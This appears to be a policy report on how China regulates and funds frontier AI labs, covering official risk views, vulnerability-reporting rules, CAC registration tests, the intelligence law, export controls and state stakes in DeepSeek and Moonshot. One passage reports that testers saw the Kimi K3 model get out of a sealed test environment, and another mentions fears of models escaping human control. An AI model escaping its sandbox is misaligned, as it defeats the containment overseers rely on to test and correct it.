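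The two sides warned about much the same dangers but differed on the remedy. Anthropic's researchers feared that powerful models would escape human control, a scenario the CAC had published two years earlier. Chen feared automated hacking, as did Anthropic when it held back Mythos. Xi and Chen want the state to apply laws, monitoring and emergency plans while development continues. This fits Brian Tse's comparison of AI with the car, since a government that worries about road deaths can introduce driving tests without asking factories to stop production.

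Officials also suspected that talk of safety was meant to turn a temporary American lead into a permanent one. The Chinese argument is roughly that American labs are ahead, so a general slowdown would preserve their lead. If Chinese labs are six months behind and both sides stop for a year, the Chinese labs will still be six months behind at the end. If chip controls stay in place, American companies will also have spent the year installing better hardware. Meanwhile, the rest of the world would rent closed American models because nobody else had caught up.

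Parts of this are reasonably well supported. Both Amodei and President Trump wanted to keep the American lead, and the US government already justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, a practice that Xi criticised in July and Chen listed as his fourth risk. An official in Beijing could also reasonably point out that the people proposing a pause would be ahead when it began.

A self-interested warning can still be true. Chen himself wrote that two American models marked a dangerous new phase in hacking, so he can hardly claim that American labs invented the danger. If those labs slowed down, Chinese banks and ministries would have more time to repair their systems. China also has an obvious interest in an American slowdown because it is behind in attack ability. The American labs would lose sales, and they would be asking for the slowdown while competing hard with each other.

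The lock-in argument is strong against a slowdown that leaves every chip control in place and lets the leader decide when it ends, but much weaker against one with joint tests, matching limits and some relief on hardware. Beijing could have proposed a slowdown of the second kind in the talks between Xi and Trump later that month. The accusation of Cold War tactics and Chen's complaint about monopoly both leave open whether such terms would be acceptable.

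### Chinese scholars disagree about whom to fear

Chinese scholars draw different lessons from the same models. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing ties to the MSS. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) worries about the concentration of power in a few technology giants, which might intensify rivalry between states.

A few months earlier, researchers at Tsinghua University had worried about nearly the opposite: the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal gangs and other groups outside any government. In March 2026 the university's Center for International Security and Strategy published six essays on the subject as *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*. The collection grew out of meetings in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. Sun Chenghao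 wrote about terrorists using highly capable language models, and Xiao Qian wrote about why people perceive the risk so differently.

These two fears imply different policies on open weights. Publishing Chinese weights reduces the danger that a handful of American companies will control the best AI, but it increases the danger that a terrorist will get a capable model, and for that danger it matters little whether the model is Chinese or American. The Tsinghua collection came out a month before the Mythos preview, so at least some Chinese specialists took destructive misuse seriously before an American company gave them a vivid example.

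Sun shares some of the suspicion of American motives that Liu Wei voiced in the *Global Times*. Liu's position makes cooperation look naive, but Sun told AFP that both countries now felt more urgency to work together, which makes it look necessary, if awkward.

The commentary on the CAC's website discusses threats to human survival, while Tse stresses Beijing's concern with present-day harm. Both accounts of the government can be accurate, because a ministry may plan for a remote disaster while spending most of its time on fraud and deepfakes.

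### Are Chinese models dangerous too, or only foreign ones?

Chen's list of six risks is one-sided. The two models he names are American, the users he criticizes are using foreign products, and the spies are foreign. He doesn't list Zhipu's GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, although by then Zhipu had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of its hacking ability, and British testers had seen Kimi K3 get out of a sealed test environment in August.

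His treatment of openness is also uneven. He warns about open-source agents that leak data, but criticises closed-source ecosystems as a tool of monopoly. He does not ask whether an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would make attacks cheaper, even though his second risk is that attacks are becoming cheap and easy. On the day the essay appeared, Caixin also reported that Xi had proposed open-source AI as an area of cooperation for BRICS, the group of emerging economies. A minister who described open Chinese models as a threat that weekend would have taken a political risk.

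A case from the same week complicates the view that the danger comes from foreign enemies. Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product, and identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Some of the people using the American model were therefore apparently in China. If students there can do this with a service that Anthropic tries to keep out of the country, they could do similar work with a downloaded Chinese model, without a foreign company monitoring their account.

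The general texts are more even-handed. The CAC's frameworks do not exempt Chinese systems, and the guidelines on agents are addressed to developers within reach of Chinese regulators, who are mostly Chinese. Chinese standards also envisage outside experts testing and auditing open models. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* essay published on 1 December, Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, called for safety requirements at every stage from a model's development to its retirement. He wants high-risk systems to have close monitoring, auditable records and a human ready to step in. He treats loss of control and malicious misuse as problems for China to manage at home, and does not mention American models.

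In the statements described here, officials accept that Chinese-made AI as a category can be dangerous, and they expect developers to deal with the danger. None of the statements names a particular Chinese model as a national-security threat, and when officials do name a product as dangerous, it belongs to a rival.

However, public silence is weak evidence of what officials believe. Naming Kimi or GLM would embarrass a national success, frighten foreign customers and give Washington an argument to use against China. A security ministry with doubts about a Chinese lab could also contact the lab privately, which it cannot do with Anthropic. Chen's call for stronger reviews and a monitoring platform is better evidence of official thinking than his choice of examples, because Chinese authorities can impose those measures only on companies within their reach.

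## What legal powers does the Chinese state have over a lab and its models?

Chinese regulators can inspect a lab, suspend its chatbot and block some of its technology from leaving the country. Before a chatbot opens to the public in China, they mainly check its answers, starting with those about politics. No published rule requires a lab to show that a new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack or help someone build a weapon. China has no comprehensive AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes, so several narrower rules apply as a model moves from training to release.

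| Stage | Main rules | Enforcer | What the rules test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ethics-review measures; data rules in the 2023 generative AI measures | Science ministry, CAC | Ethical risk, lawful data |
| Finding software flaws | 2021 vulnerability rules | Industry ministry, CAC, police | Prompt reporting and repair |
| Opening a public service in China | 2023 measures | CAC and its local offices | Mostly content |
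| Running the service | 2023 measures, Cybersecurity Law | CAC, police, other ministries | Content, data protection, network security |
| Transferring technology abroad | Export catalogue, October 2026 registration | Commerce and science ministries | Which technology leaves, who gets it and why |

### Training

A lab does not need a licence to train a model in China, however capable the model is. The main AI rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A lab could therefore train a model that hacks better than Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it internally without filing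 anything under these measures. MiniMax's internal model for cryptography research seems to fall within the exemption.

The measures apply to training only once the lab opens a public service. The lab's training data must then come from lawful sources and not infringe intellectual property, and the lab needs consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Inspectors can ask where the data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithms work, and the lab has to help them. The answers would reveal stolen data, but providing them does not require a lab to remove material on cyberattacks, which Moonshot did by choice.

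Ethics rules apply earlier, at the research stage. Under measures in force since December 2023, an organisation whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions must have an ethics committee of at least seven members, some of them from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's policy also requires at least seven members for its release committee, so that committee may double as the legally required ethics committee. If it does, outside experts who attend only by invitation would not seem to meet the requirement for outside members.

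The committee normally reviews the lab's own projects, and a few types of work also need a second review by outside experts. *AI laws and regulation in China*, by the law firm CMS, lists two that matter here: models that can mobilise the public or guide its thinking, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. A chatbot could fall into the first group because it influences opinion, and an agent that runs a power station could fall into the second. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking doesn't fit either description well, unless its developer intends it for a setting with safety or health risks. Chinese regulators have since added AI-specific rules on ethics review, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

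### When a model finds software flaws in bulk

A new model may find hundreds of unknown flaws during testing, as GLM-5.3 and M4 did. The industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security wrote the relevant rules in 2021 for human researchers. A company that makes software or hardware must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry's platform within two days of learning about it. The report covers the affected versions, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do. The company must also repair the flaw promptly, but the report is usually due long before a repair is ready.

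This duty falls on the maker of the product. The rules only encourage others who find a flaw to tell the maker. Zhipu wrote little, if any, of the software in which GLM-5.3 found flaws, so on a plain reading it did not have to report most of them to the ministry. The duty probably does apply if a lab has built the faulty code into software it supplies to customers.

In practice, officials have expected more than the text requires. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool that Alibaba had not written, and told the American foundation that maintains the tool. Chinese media reported that the industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Managers at an AI lab that knew of a thousand unreported flaws would therefore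 have good reason to report them to the ministry, even if the text did not require it.

The 2021 rules also forbid anyone to pass details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. Zhipu may warn an American open-source project about a bug in its code, but it could not lawfully send its whole list of flaws to CAISI. The rules separately forbid publishing tools made specifically for attacks that exploit flaws. A general-purpose model is probably not such a tool, though no Chinese court is known to have ruled on this.

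The ministry's platform passes reports to a police notification centre and to China's national computer emergency team. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that an office of the MSS was among the emergency team's partners with access to reported flaws. In 2022, Microsoft concluded that the rules were probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The rules themselves set out the reporting duty and the route to the emergency team. The claim that intelligence officers turn reports into attacks is an inference, though a reasonable one, and there is no public case of a flaw found by AI being reported and then used in this way.

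The two-day reporting rule matters more when models find software flaws in bulk. Suppose a large software company uses a model to find 20 flaws a day in its own products and needs 30 days to repair each one. If it reports each flaw on the second day, the ministry would know about the flaw for 28 days before it is repaired. At any moment the ministry would know of about 560 unrepaired flaws (20 × 28). Officials could use the list to warn hospitals and power companies, or to break into foreign systems that run the same software. The 2021 rules do not stop the state from doing both.

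### Opening the service to the public

Anyone who offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice this covers every general chatbot open to the Chinese public. The lab applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and waits for approval, so the regulator has more power than the official term "filing" suggests.

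The assessment is based on a technical standard that a national standards committee issued in February 2024. A version with the status of a national standard took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The lab prepares at least 2,000 test questions and draws a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The lab also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject would fail.

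Some of these questions overlap with destructive capability, since the list of forbidden content includes terrorism and violence. But the test counts acceptable answers and does not measure what a determined user could achieve with the model's help. One bad answer in ten may be tolerable for offensive remarks about historical figures, but it is far too many for instructions on spreading a virus. The lab is also seeking approval for a service, so server-side filters can help it pass even if it later publishes the weights without them.

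Officials have sometimes run the tests themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that CAC staff had visited AI companies and tested their models with batches of questions. An unnamed employee at one company said the company had failed the first time and needed months of adjustments. This account is weak evidence of how the process works in 2026, but it fits the emphasis of the published standard.

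The volume of approvals suggests a fairly standard check. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed registration, more than two a day on average, bringing the total to 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a lighter local procedure because they only call on a model that is already registered. Thoroughly examining each new service for dangerous abilities would require far more testing than any Chinese agency has publicly described.

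### Running the service

Even after registration, a provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must act under Article 14 of the generative AI measures, for example by limiting or closing the account. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. If DeepSeek learned that someone had used its hosted model to attack a bank, it would have to tell officials, regardless of its own incident policy. This duty is of little use against an attacker who has downloaded the weights.

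Regulators can issue warnings and order corrections for violations that other laws do not cover, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the 2026 increase in enforcement mainly to requirements to label AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors, and much of the year's enforcement has had little to do with dangerous models.

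The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes the law's first article on AI. Legislators added it after members of the national legislature's standing committee, local governments and members of the public asked for a response to the technology's rapid growth, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. Most of the article promises state support for research, training data and computing power. It also commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but does not specify what a lab must test or when it must stop.

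The law's higher penalties could still affect a lab. Operators of critical infrastructure now face fines of up to 10 million yuan for the gravest security failures, and other network operators face up to 2 million, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Even the larger fine is only 0.0025% of what investors thought DeepSeek was worth in June, so the threat of having its service suspended should worry a lab far more. The amended law also covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas the old version covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. Beijing could use it to freeze the assets of a foreign hacker who used a downloaded Chinese model to attack a Chinese company.

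Victims may be able to sue, but they would have to prove fault as well as harm, because a Supreme People's Court opinion takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A claimant could argue that releasing a model without a serious hacking test counts as fault, and courts might one day agree, but this is not settled law.

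China is still some way from passing a broader AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was speeding up research into one, according to The Straits Times. Legal scholars have written at least three model laws, and experts were circulating drafts again in October, but none of these texts is legally binding.

### Does any state body test for dangerous abilities?

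The China AI Safety and Development Association is the closest Chinese equivalent to AISI and CAISI, at least by name. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

The association brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its main early role was to represent China in international discussions. It has no known power to demand a model from a lab or delay a release. Some of its members test models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published evaluations of frontier risks, but it is a research institute, not a regulator.

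The state may be moving towards more testing. In July 2026 the journalist Richard Chen reported that the authorities had started to build a safety benchmark for AI models (*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). His report mentions data leaks and made-up answers, which are very different concerns from bioweapons. A benchmark also doesn't determine what happens to a lab whose model scores badly.

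In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that China regulated applications and placed only "modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models on which applications are built. Lu attributed this to officials seeing the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expected more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

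Schaefer's forecast is plausible, but no such requirement has appeared since. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies either. Chinese standards do let developers commission outside assessments. There is no public evidence that a state body tested Kimi K3.1 Pro for hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights, but a security agency could be testing models in secret and would have little reason to announce it.

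### The duty to help the intelligence services

Foreign governments worry about a different set of powers, those in the 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" and to keep what they learn secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the "necessary" help. People who obstruct intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

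On the broad reading, the MSS can ask any Chinese company for almost anything, and the company has to comply and keep the request secret. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, argued in Lawfare in 2017 that the law had turned a defensive duty to protect state security into something closer to an offensive one. An AI lab could have to hand over users' conversations, give officers a model months before its release, or lend engineers to a hacking project. The law does not define intelligence work narrowly enough to rule any of these out.

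The narrower reading gives more weight to the qualifications. Help must be "in accordance with law", and Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun relied on limits like these in 2018, when it advised Huawei that Chinese law did not empower the authorities to make the company plant backdoors in its equipment. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation project China Law Translate, has also argued that foreigners read too much into Article 7, which he says states a general principle and does not give the authorities unlimited power. The law punishes obstruction, but it is not clear that simply declining to help would count.

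This disagreement over the text matters less than it seems. In response to the Huawei opinion, Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued that the written limits mean little if a company cannot enforce them in an independent court. Daum, on the other side of the disagreement, reaches a similar practical conclusion, that the Party could press a company to cooperate even without the intelligence law. Whether a lab could successfully refuse would depend on its founder's political standing and how badly the agency wanted its help, and a legal argument based on Article 8 would be unlikely to protect it.

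The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when those agencies request data through the proper approval process, and a company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. The state's power to obtain chat logs from a service hosted in China is therefore well established, but its legal power to order an engineer to build something is less clear. There is no public record of the Ministry of State Security using any of these provisions against an AI lab.

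If a foreign company runs downloaded weights on its own computers, the lab has no conversations to hand over. The remaining worry is that an agency might ask the lab to hide a weakness in the model before publication.

### Travel limits on AI staff

No published rule bans AI researchers as a group from going abroad, but officials can legally stop individuals. China's exit law lets the authorities keep a citizen in the country if their leaving might endanger national security or interests. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law gives the Ministry of State Security a similar power over people who might threaten national security once they are abroad.

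The evidence that officials have used travel limits on AI staff comes mainly from unnamed people.

- The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Its sources described this as guidance, not a formal ban, and said officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them.
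- The Information, an American technology publication, reported the next month that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports and could not travel freely. The report had DeepSeek's parent company holding the passports, so it is unclear how far the idea came from the state.
- The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that China had barred two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta. That was a dispute over a foreign takeover, and Manus built agents on top of other companies' models.

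Several well-sourced news organisations have reported restrictions, so some probably exist, but their extent is much less certain. The reports do not show that every frontier lab has to collect passports, or that officials were responding to a model's dangerous capabilities. Fear of losing talent and trade secrets explains all three cases at least as well.

### Export controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export and a longer list of those they may export only under restrictions, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) explains. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as Beijing's latest attempt to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national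 security and its competition with Washington.

The draft revision of China's export-control catalogue comes closer than any other Chinese rule to naming a destructive capability. It would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it. The ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

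For models with restricted technology, the export rules depend on how the lab reaches foreign users. Installing the model on a customer's machines abroad counts as an export. If the lab puts it on its own cloud servers abroad, it can get an automatic licence. Offering access through an API, an app or a website does not count as an export of the model's technology, and neither does providing a lightweight version that runs on a user's device. These rules make sense as a way to keep technology under Chinese control, but they do less to prevent misuse, since a foreign criminal can also do harm through an API.

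One part of the proposal already binds companies. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). Registration covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control. The announcement does not describe a test that an exporter has to pass, and companies decide whether their technology is on the list.

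### Publishing weights without a service in China

If a lab uploads a new model's weights to a foreign website without offering a chatbot in China, the generative AI measures probably do not apply. They cover services to the public in mainland China, and a file on a foreign server is hard to describe as one. The lab would then not have to register with the CAC, pass the content test or get a regulator's approval under the measures, though its own ethics committee might review the project.

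The export rules are less clear. The ministries exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, but a new model's weights are not public until the lab publishes them. For that first publication, the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised an automatic licence, approved more or less as soon as the company files. Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight", which matches the government's stated intention.

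That promise is about the permanent catalogue, not the temporary registration rule, which lists licences for use abroad but doesn't mention open-source releases. An open licence lets people everywhere use the model, so on a literal reading a lab should register before openly releasing a model that contains a listed technology. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the rule took effect, and it is not publicly known whether the company registered.

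The other gap is in the banned category. Automatic licences apply only to restricted technology, and Chinese law does not license exports of banned technology at all. Officials could read the ban on AI technology for generating malicious code as covering frontier models that can write working exploits. A lab could then not lawfully publish the weights of its most capable models. The drafters more likely had specialised attack tools in mind, since the spokesperson also said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that products made with a listed technology would not be covered. But the ministry has not explained when a general-purpose model counts as the technology itself rather than a product made with it.

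Officials do not need to settle that question to stop a particular release. Webster argues that the government can prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights "through legal or other means", and infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that it did not see them as an unacceptable risk. All the leading labs run services in China that the CAC could suspend, so they would have reason to take a quiet request seriously. But officials would need to know what a model can do before its weights are uploaded, and no published rule requires the lab to tell them.

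## What does state money in the labs buy?

State money has so far mostly bought a claim on future profits. State-backed investors put about 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek during 2026, nearly a fifth of what the company raised, and almost all of that money came without voting rights. One state fund can vote, but it holds less than half a percent of the company. Government bodies own larger stakes in Moonshot and Zhipu, though in both cases a founder or founding group holds far more. The state can inspect a lab or suspend its chatbot without owning a share, so a stake matters only for what it adds to those powers.

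### DeepSeek's first outside round

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it closed a round of about 51 billion yuan (roughly US$7.5 billion). Liang Wenfeng supplied 20 billion of that. Tencent put in 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital 3 billion each, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The National AI Fund, a state vehicle that buys stakes in AI companies, contributed about 1 billion.

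Nearly all the outsiders had to invest through a limited partnership, in which they supply money and share the gains while a general partner makes the decisions. Liang owns 99% of the company that acts as general partner. The investors received no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

Only the National AI Fund bought shares in DeepSeek's operating company directly and kept the voting rights. It was reportedly also exempt from the lock-up, although the shareholder agreement that would confirm this is not public.

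In June, Jiang reported that Liang was the largest backer of DeepSeek's funding round, and in July the company register listed the National AI Fund as the new state shareholder. Two articles published before the round closed had named a different state fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which finances Chinese chipmakers. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* named it as the lead investor in May. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, also named the Big Fund and wrote that DeepSeek's first outside cheque had come from the Chinese government.

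The two funds are easy to confuse because the Big Fund's third phase was a founding investor in the National AI Fund, which began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The difference matters because a lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms for everyone else, whereas the National AI Fund supplied about 2% of the money.

### How small is the fund's stake?

The fund's stake should equal its payment divided by the company's value after the round. A payment of 1 billion yuan at the 400 billion valuation given by Jiang's source would buy 0.25%. The register shows a slightly larger stake, 0.28%, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

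The valuation explains the gap. STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026) reports that Tencent holds about a third of the investors' partnership. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, so the partnership must have raised about 30 billion. The partnership received 8.52% of DeepSeek, which values the whole company at about 350 billion yuan. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives the fund's payment more exactly as 980 million yuan, which is 0.28% of that valuation.

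Liang held 81.6% at the time, by WireScreen's calculation, about 290 times the fund's stake. He also controlled the partnership's votes, which raised his total voting share to at least 90%.

The fund's 0.28% vote cannot change the result of any shareholder decision at DeepSeek. Under China's Company Law, the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles, need two-thirds of the votes, and Liang alone has more than that. A shareholder needs a tenth of the votes to call an extraordinary meeting, which is more than 30 times the fund's stake.

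As a direct shareholder, the fund has a right to information. DeepSeek's operating company is a limited liability company, so any shareholder, however small its stake, can inspect the minutes of shareholder meetings, board resolutions and financial reports. A shareholder with a proper purpose can also ask to see the account books. Tencent put ten times as much money into the round, but it invested through a partnership, which doesn't give it the same right, though it may have negotiated one.

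The fund could therefore learn how much DeepSeek spends on chips and what its board has formally decided, but not necessarily that a new model can hack into banks. DeepSeek's ethics committee handles the riskier releases, and its internal analysis of a model's dangers is neither an account book nor a board resolution.

The fund may have more influence in conversation than at a vote. A manager who speaks for a national fund can raise a concern informally, and Liang would have reason to listen. But that influence comes from the state behind the fund, so an official with no shares could raise the same concern.

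### The pause and the second round

DeepSeek was negotiating a second funding round within weeks of closing the first. In late July it verbally told some prospective investors that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days as expected. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, attributed the pause partly to Liang's frustration that his remarks to the first-round investors had leaked. Their sources were unnamed, and they described the talks as still fluid.

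The pause was short and did not visibly lower DeepSeek's valuation. The company's new investment partnership dates from August, according to 第一财经, and by the end of October the company had raised 105.5 billion yuan (about US$15.8 billion). In July it had wanted a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. It got about 510 billion, or 615.5 billion including the new money.

Fan and Li put DeepSeek's original fundraising target at 10 billion yuan or more, while 第一财经 gives 50 billion. Chinese media relayed details of the round that The Information had obtained for *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), DeepSeek doubled its target midway because prices for Nvidia's best chips kept rising and because it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom proved to be a bubble.

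State-backed investors supplied 27% of this round, up from 2% in June. The register of the new partnership, which DeepSeek's investors joined in November, supports the 27% figure. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.57% of the partnership, and the payments below are estimates based on the same price per unit. Each investor's indirect holding in DeepSeek is its share of the partnership multiplied by the partnership's 17.3% stake.

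| State-backed investor | Share of partnership | Approximate payment | Indirect share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8 billion yuan | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8 billion yuan | 1.3% |
| Fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% | 5 billion yuan | 0.8% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3 billion yuan | 0.5% |
| CICC, an investment bank, through two vehicles | 1.91% | 2 billion yuan | 0.3% |
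| Fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker | 1.60% | 1.7 billion yuan | 0.3% |

These payments come to nearly 28 billion yuan. With another 1 billion from the National AI Fund, the total is 27% of the round.

The investors in the table have no votes in DeepSeek. 郑 reports that the second round kept money separate from voting rights, and 钛媒体 reports that the investors all joined the partnership as limited partners. The general partner is again Liang's company, which makes the partnership's decisions while owning 0.0001% of its capital. China Mobile, one of China's largest state-owned companies, accepted weaker rights in DeepSeek than the National AI Fund had obtained for an eighth of the money.

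One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to enter such a structure, STAR Market Daily reported. Other investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and were told there was essentially no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also screened the people behind the funds, rejected at least one, and gave investors little information about itself. These details come from unnamed people close to the deal, but they fit the terms in the register.

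The National AI Fund seems to have invested directly a second time. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum used to calculate shareholdings in Chinese companies, rose by 3,471,211 yuan. The new partnership took 3,438,974 yuan of this, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). At the price the partnership paid, the remaining 32,237 yuan would have cost about 980 million yuan, almost exactly what the fund invested in June. If the fund bought these remaining shares, its stake is now about 0.39%. Without a second purchase, the new shares would have diluted its stake to 0.23%.

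Liang's own holding fell to about 67.4%, IT之家 reports, which reduces his share of any future profits. But his share of the votes probably rose a little, to about 92%, because he controls the votes of the new partnership as well as the old one.

### State money several layers down

The register lists only direct owners. If one of them is a fund, identifying the owners behind it means looking up the fund's investors, and then their investors. Securities Times (证券时报) found that several big state-owned banks, including Bank of China and ICBC, hold tiny interests in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund. The June figure of 2% comes entirely from the National AI Fund, so it does not include the banks' interests.

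Suppose a city's finance bureau owns 40% of a fund, the fund supplies 25% of a partnership's money, and the partnership owns 10% of a lab. The bureau's interest in the lab is 40% of 25% of 10%, or 1%, so it would receive about 1% of the proceeds from a sale, before fees. But the partnership's manager, who may never have met anyone from the bureau, casts the vote for the whole 10%.

WireScreen did this tracing for Moonshot's Beijing company and found that 18 government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1%, though none of the 13 direct shareholders is a government body. The national pension fund has the most, 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7% and the central government's agency for state-owned companies with 1.3%. The smallest holding, 0.1%, belongs to a district office.

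The state's full share could be higher than 18.1%. WireScreen lists state enterprises (4.5%) and government guidance funds (3.6%) separately and does not add them to that figure. State-linked insurers hold another 1.8%. But these percentages cover only Moonshot's operating company in Beijing. Moonshot also has a parent company abroad, where venture investors hold their shares, and its shareholder register is not public. The 18.1% stake in the Beijing company may therefore not represent the same share of Moonshot's value.

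| Lab | Founder or founding group | Known state holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, November 2026 | Liang: 67.4% of shares, about 92% of votes | About 5%, of which 0.39% with votes |
| Moonshot, August 2026 | Yang Zhilin: 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1%, through funds and partnerships |
| Zhipu, at listing | Eight shareholders acting together: 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
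| MiniMax, 2026 | Yan Junjie: 22.7% of shares after a July sale, 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure published by WireScreen |

The DeepSeek row includes state-owned companies such as China Mobile, which WireScreen would classify separately from government bodies. Under WireScreen's stricter definition, the gap between Moonshot and DeepSeek is wider than the table shows.

State investment in Moonshot does not necessarily give the government more say there than at DeepSeek, and it constrains the company much less than a single official with a 1% stake and a veto would. The pension fund needs returns to pay pensions, and Yangzhou's city government, which has 1%, presumably wants its money to grow. To influence Moonshot, eighteen bodies at different levels of government would have to agree on a goal and then persuade the managers of the funds through which they invest. Even then, Yang would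 still have more than half the shares in the Beijing company.

Zhipu's state investors are easier to see because the company had to publish a prospectus to list in Hong Kong. MiniMax's largest outside shareholder is Alibaba, a competitor, with 12.6%. StepFun, another Shanghai start-up, also took state money in its January 2026 funding round, from city investment vehicles and China Life.

### Golden shares

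A golden share is a small stake that carries special powers. In China it is usually about 1% of an important subsidiary, and it comes with a board seat and sometimes a veto. These powers come from the company's articles or a shareholder agreement, so they depend little on the size of the stake.

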